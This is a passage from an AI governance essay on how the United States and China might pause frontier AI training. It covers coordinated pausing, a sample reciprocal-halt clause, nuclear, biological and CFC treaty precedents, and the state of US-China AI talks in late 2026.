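So far, there are few public signs that the companies have kept their September promises. AI Futures Project mentioned METR's access to Anthropic's systems in August, so that access cannot have resulted from Amodei's essay or the accord. Anthropic has postponed the first training of its next model by about two months. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

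A voluntary pause can give a company practice at stopping a run and free its staff for security work. In an emergency, it could also give the government some time to act. However, competitors may carry on. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes a remedy. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and the others are told and pause related work too. They resume only once they have adequate precautions. The company that finds the danger first would then not fall behind for admitting it. But the scheme works best with tests that all the companies accept, which the accord does not yet provide, and a private agreement could breach antitrust law.

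No company can promise that its country will stay halted, and a new American competitor would not have to join a voluntary pause. Chinese negotiators would therefore have little reason to offer anything in return for such a pause, though they might for a law.

### A decision within weeks

These preparations would take months or years at the usual speed of government. *The Scramble*, an essay from September 2026, imagines a president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls the heads of the AI companies to the White House. The essay predicts something like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days and left the main decisions to about 15 people. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

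| Phase | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The scramble | 2–4 weeks | The government decides to act and works out a first deal |
| Interim deal | About 3 months | Strict rules apply to the largest data centres, mostly through executive action |
| Durable deal | Open | Other countries join, Congress may act, and verification improves |
| Safe superintelligence | Open | Development proceeds if people want it and know how to do it safely |

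At the start, American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" that set out what they would not do and how they would check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, but the government could reward companies that signed and pressure those that refused. The charter could build on the White House accord, since some of the same companies already plan to meet about standards.

The charter would let companies continue development until they were close to AI that improves itself without effective limits, so somebody would have to recognise the last safe moment to stop. One reader objected that stopping now would be simpler and more robust, but the author had already argued that nobody has the political will for that. If both are right, access to the companies' internal evaluations is the most urgent preparation, because without it the president would depend on the companies to say when the moment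 had come.

The author also disagrees with the Institute for Progress about verification. Fewer than 100 people work on it full-time, and the author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold after an interim deal. The few people available now should therefore work on what a frightened government would trust on the first day, such as satellite images, heat monitoring, chip accounting and inspection procedures. This is a good reason to put simple tools first, but not to postpone work that will take years whatever the budget. Engineers cannot design a new secure chip, manufacture it and install it across two countries during a three-month deal.

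The monitoring methods used in the Cuban crisis would work less well for AI. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, but American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles as they left. Satellites can detect heat from a data centre, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers. A first deal might therefore have to switch chips off or ban something an inspector can recognise by eye. One reader of the essay suggested banning the fast network cables between racks of chips, which a large training run needs.

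A crisis like this would leave no time to pass a bill like Sanders and Casar's. The president would have to use existing powers, so a national-first plan needs an executive order ready as well as a statute. The author thinks the American lead gives the United States a little room to start without China. The scramble and the interim deal would take about four months. If China refused to join and the United States stopped for all four months anyway, it would still be ahead on the author's estimate that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up. On the cautious assumption that the lead is four months and China does not slow down, the lead would be gone.

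Treaty-first plans would have to change more. MIRI's stages of declarations, information sharing and trials would have to fit into a few weeks, and negotiators would have to skip whatever the two governments had not already done. AI 2040: Plan A fits a crisis better because its pause comes before the main negotiations. The two sides would still need a short text ready to sign, a list of the data centres it covered and inspectors who knew what to look for. If these were ready, an American order and a deal with China might come only weeks apart, and it would matter much less which came first.

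## From the first step to a wider agreement

Once one country has stopped its own developers, the next government needs a reason to follow. The first country can set an example, make an offer that expires, pass a law whose terms depend on what rivals do, use trade measures, or set up an inspection body that others can join. Governments have tried all of these with other dangerous technologies, with very mixed results.

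### What makes a second country move

Imitation is the easiest of these because nobody has to negotiate. It works best when the other government already wants to stop. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. Both men were worried about warheads scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union. In August 1985 Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan kept testing, and Gorbachev resumed after almost 19 months. AI Futures Project's hope that China might follow an American slowdown depends on Beijing seeing its interests as Gorbachev did in 1991, rather than as Reagan did in 1985.

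A reciprocal offer adds a deadline. The first country stops for a fixed time and extends the halt only if the other stops too, which limits its loss and forces the other side to respond. Washington and Beijing already do this in trade. China has paused its curbs on US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It extended the pause in late November 2026, a few days before the deadline, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

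Offers can also stall before they are agreed. In September the United States and China proposed matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each, but they had not finalised the plan by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen* (2026). Beijing wants the cuts before it buys more American farm goods. If it took the same approach to a halt, it would ask for a concession before halting, and the American lead would shrink while the two sides negotiated.

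A legislature can pass a law that makes its own country's halt depend on what other countries do. In October 1992 the US Congress suspended nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a limited number after that, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that month. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never decided that they had, so the higher target never applied. A law on AI needs a condition closer to the American one, because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, while governments can argue for years about which commitments are comparable.

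Trade measures raise the cost of staying out of an agreement, as the middle-power coalition hopes to do, but they bring a country in only if joining ends them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The new limits have reportedly slowed some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). But Beijing cannot get the limits lifted by halting frontier development, so they give it no reason to join an agreement. They also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which will make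 the threat of chip limits weaker later. Alibaba is already training its next flagship model on its own chips.

A shared verification body lets a country join existing arrangements instead of negotiating new ones, and it can start work before the ban takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory commission still built a worldwide sensor network, which detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and countries that sign the treaty get the data. An AI body could begin with a few states that inspect one another's data centres by a common procedure and share what they learn with each new member. This would require more trust than the test-ban network does, because inspectors would have to enter the data centres, while seismometers can detect an explosion from another continent.

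### A sample clause

An American law could combine a deadline, a condition and inspections. The wording below is deliberately plain, and the numbers are illustrative.

1. No American developer may train a model with more than 10^25 operations. This halt starts today and lasts 60 days.
2. If China announces the same limit within those 60 days, the halt continues for another 60 while the two governments arrange inspections.
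3. Once each country's inspectors are working in the other's declared data centres, the halt renews every 90 days for as long as both sides keep to the limit.
4. If there is proof that a Chinese developer has broken the limit, and China does not stop the work within 14 days, American developers may train models up to the size of the Chinese one, but no larger.
5. An independent panel estimates the American lead every month by a published method. If the lead falls to two months, the halt ends, whatever the date.
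6. If China stops later, the American halt resumes 30 days after inspectors confirm it.

Suppose that the American lead is six months and that China works at full speed until it stops.

| What China does | What happens to the American halt | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on day 45 and admits inspectors by day 120 | Renews every 90 days | Stays at 4.5 months |
| Does not answer | Ends on day 60 | 4 months |
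| Announces a halt on day 59, keeps training and never admits inspectors | Ends on day 120 | 2 months |
| Stops on day 45 and admits inspectors, but runs a hidden project at a fifth of its normal speed | Loosens when someone proves the breach | Falls from 4.5 months by 0.2 months each month |

If China matches the halt, it stays four and a half months behind the United States. Beijing may refuse for that reason, so American negotiators would probably have to offer something else, such as more chips for inference in data centres that inspectors can visit.

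A false acceptance is the most damaging way to stall. Chinese officials could announce a halt and then spend two months arguing over inspectors' visas. The United States would then lose two more months of its lead than if China had not responded. If the lead were only four months at the start, the panel would have to end the halt at about day 60, and the second period would never begin. The two governments therefore need to agree on the inspection procedure before the halt begins.

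Cheating would be slower. At a fifth of normal speed, a hidden project would need about a year to cut the lead from four and a half months to two. At full speed, it would need only two and a half months, but a project that big would be much harder to hide. The panel would do little to detect either, because a secret model does not appear on public benchmarks. Only inspectors, intelligence agencies or a whistleblower could expose one.

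The fourth rule is meant to make the response believable. A president might hesitate to end the whole arrangement over one forbidden training run, but could more easily let American companies match it. The rule also limits what China can gain, because any advantage from a discovered run lasts only until American companies catch up.

China would need a similar rule, since it has just as much reason to worry that the United States might cheat. If both governments adopted the clause, each naming the other, they would have most of what a treaty would provide without signing one.

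### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States sought a treaty on nuclear weapons before it would give up its own. On 14 June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, with inspectors and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative, in which countries would first ban the weapons, destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect, and then work out controls.

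The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet support.

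Neither side limited its weapons work in the meantime. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech and went on building more. The Soviet Union continued its own programme and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over three years after the offer.

MIRI's early stages have the same gap, because companies could keep training until the full treaty took effect. A halt is easier to agree on than Baruch's proposal in one respect, because nobody yet has superintelligence and a halt would not leave one side holding it. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to renounce a weapon that the Americans already had. There is less time to negotiate now, though, because the US lead in AI is a matter of months, whereas its nuclear monopoly in 1946 gave it time for three years of talks.

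### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to nuclear testing. It did so on 31 March 1958, just after a long series of tests, and reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. Those two countries completed their own tests before stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were due to open in Geneva, and to extend the suspension a year at a time if the talks made progress. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. After it set off two more explosions in the first days of November, all three countries stopped.

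The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Eisenhower let his formal promise expire at the end of 1959 but did not resume testing. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a huge new series of tests, which it had prepared while its diplomats were talking in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the country had learned never again to offer an uninspected moratorium.

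On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. British, American and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, agreed on a treaty in ten days and signed it on 5 August. They could move so fast because they had five years of talks behind them and left out underground tests, the hardest problem. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. More than 100 other countries later joined. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

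The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best precedent for a reciprocal halt. A conditional promise got the rivals to stop testing within about seven months, before they had agreed on a treaty. But the side that prepared in secret gained most when the moratorium collapsed, which makes it the best warning about such a halt too. An AI company could do the same by stockpiling chips, data and ideas.

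AI development is harder to restrict by agreement than nuclear testing was, for two reasons. First, a training run produces no tremors or fallout that other countries could detect, so negotiators cannot avoid the need for inspections by banning only what is detectable from outside. Second, the powers that stopped testing in 1958 kept weapons that already worked, so the pause did not immediately threaten their security. A country that stops frontier training does not know what its rival will be able to do a year later.

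### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally in November 1969. The United States was not acting entirely alone, because Britain had presented a draft convention that July. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, 28 months after Nixon's announcement.

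The Soviet Union did not keep to the convention. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Even with strong suspicions, other members could do little, because complaints under the convention went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

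Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections after it took effect, negotiating from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Drafters who leave inspections for a later round should expect a similar dispute, because any member that is cheating by then will have a say in the rules.

A frontier data centre is larger and easier to find than a laboratory full of fermenters, so a Chinese violation on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme would be harder to hide for two decades. But an American president who halted AI development would give up far more than Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons, so could not wait nearly as long for proof that China had stopped too.

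### Spray cans and the ozone layer, 1978–1987

In March 1978 American regulators banned most aerosol sprays that contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Sweden had announced a ban two months earlier, and Canada and Norway followed. In 1980 the European Community instead froze its capacity to make the two main CFCs and cut their use in aerosols by 30%.

These national measures slowed the damage for a time, but they also made a treaty harder to reach. When talks began, each side proposed what it had already done at home. The countries that had banned CFCs in aerosols wanted everyone to do the same, while the Europeans wanted everyone to cap production, which would have left European factories room to grow. Meanwhile other uses of CFCs grew, and by the mid-1980s world output was roughly back at its 1974 level. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits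 on CFCs.

Three things broke the deadlock. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American producers, who feared strict rules that would bind only them, endorsed international limits in 1986. Members of Congress also proposed restricting imports from countries that did not act. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nine and a half years after the American ban.

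The protocol used several of the mechanisms at once. It could take effect only when at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every UN member. Members also reviewed the science regularly and could tighten the limits without a new treaty, so a planned 50% cut became a complete phase-out within five years.

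The Montreal Protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell.

The combination of a high threshold, a trade ban and help for latecomers is well worth copying in a treaty draft. The politics will be harder to copy, because a country that goes on training frontier models might gain power over the others. A country that went on making spray cans with CFCs gained no such power, and producers could sell substitutes.

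### Measured against the American lead

Treaties have taken much longer than the four to eight months that a cautious plan would allow for a lone halt.

| Case | First mover | Interim measure | Until the rival restricted itself | Until a treaty was ready to sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | US, June 1946 | None | Never | Never | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Nuclear tests | Soviet Union, March 1958 | Joint moratorium, 1958–61 | 7 months | 5 years 4 months | Partial ban that largely held |
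| Biological weapons | US, November 1969 | American renunciation | Promised in 1972 but not done | 2 years 4 months | Secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | US, March 1978 | National aerosol bans | 2 years | 9 years 6 months | Near-complete phase-out |

With a six-month lead, the United States could wait 28 months for a treaty only if China worked at about a fifth of its normal pace. To wait as long as the test-ban treaty took, it would need China to slow to less than a tenth.

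When one country halts alone, though, the date its rival restricts itself matters more than the date of the treaty, because the halting country stops losing ground once its rival stops. By that measure, the 1958 moratorium just about fits within an eight-month lead, and the other three cases do not. The sample clause is meant to reproduce the moratorium and add the inspectors it lacked.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

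Trump ruled out one route to a wider agreement on 22 September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He compared people who warn of disaster from AI with those who warn about climate change. Just before the assembly, leaders of more than 20 countries had signed a call for binding safety measures, but the United States and China had not.

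Three days later he agreed with Xi Jinping to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. So he objects to control by an international body but will at least talk to Beijing directly. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). One possible compromise is to follow the test-ban treaty of 1963, which three powers wrote among themselves and then opened to all countries.

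The dialogue had already begun. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and the two governments agreed to meet again. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would happen "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November".

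On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel was still only an outline, and a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Neither government had published a definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a break-in carried out with AI would count.

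Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was a spoken agreement that humans must take part in military decisions. Neither government explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). This informal remark is the closest he has come to endorsing a shared limit, but he added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

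It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By 4 December there was no public sign that they had held it, and no published result. The White House had promised an exchange only "by" November, so it could say that the Shenzhen summit met that deadline. Either way, the autumn's known results are a channel without public operating rules, a plan to compare tests and a spoken promise about weapons, none of which limits anyone's training.

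Relations have since worsened. On 4 December Beijing accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", Anews reported. The two leaders still expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

### What the dialogue could support

The dialogue best fits the earliest stage of a shared verification body. If officials agreed on what counts as an incident, named the people at each end of the line and ran a drill, they would have the start of a joint technical staff. If they also compared test methods, they might learn which results each side would believe. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be the first agenda item that could lead to duties for companies,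 although it still would not restrict training.

Even this may go slowly. The two armed forces have long discussed how to avoid accidents, and they met several times in the autumn. In November they were still working on a memorandum about accident prevention, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

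The two governments could use the same contacts to negotiate a reciprocal offer. Bessent and He already manage a trade truce full of matching concessions and expiry dates, and their leaders met three times between May and November 2026. Washington could propose something like the sample clause to Xi at the Miami summit, but it does not want to. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead", and he regards American labs at the frontier as the best defence against Chinese models. China also has no American halt to imitate, and a conditional law would have to get past Trump's veto.

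The United States could offer to relax its chip controls, as Beijing wants. But relaxing them would shorten the American lead, which is what would let the United States halt temporarily without falling behind. A drafter could limit the concession to chips in data centres that are open to inspectors and set up only for inference.

In the AFP explainer carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, halting alone would gradually weaken the confidence that makes talks possible, so an American president would do better to make the offer on the first day of a halt than to wait to see whether China follows.
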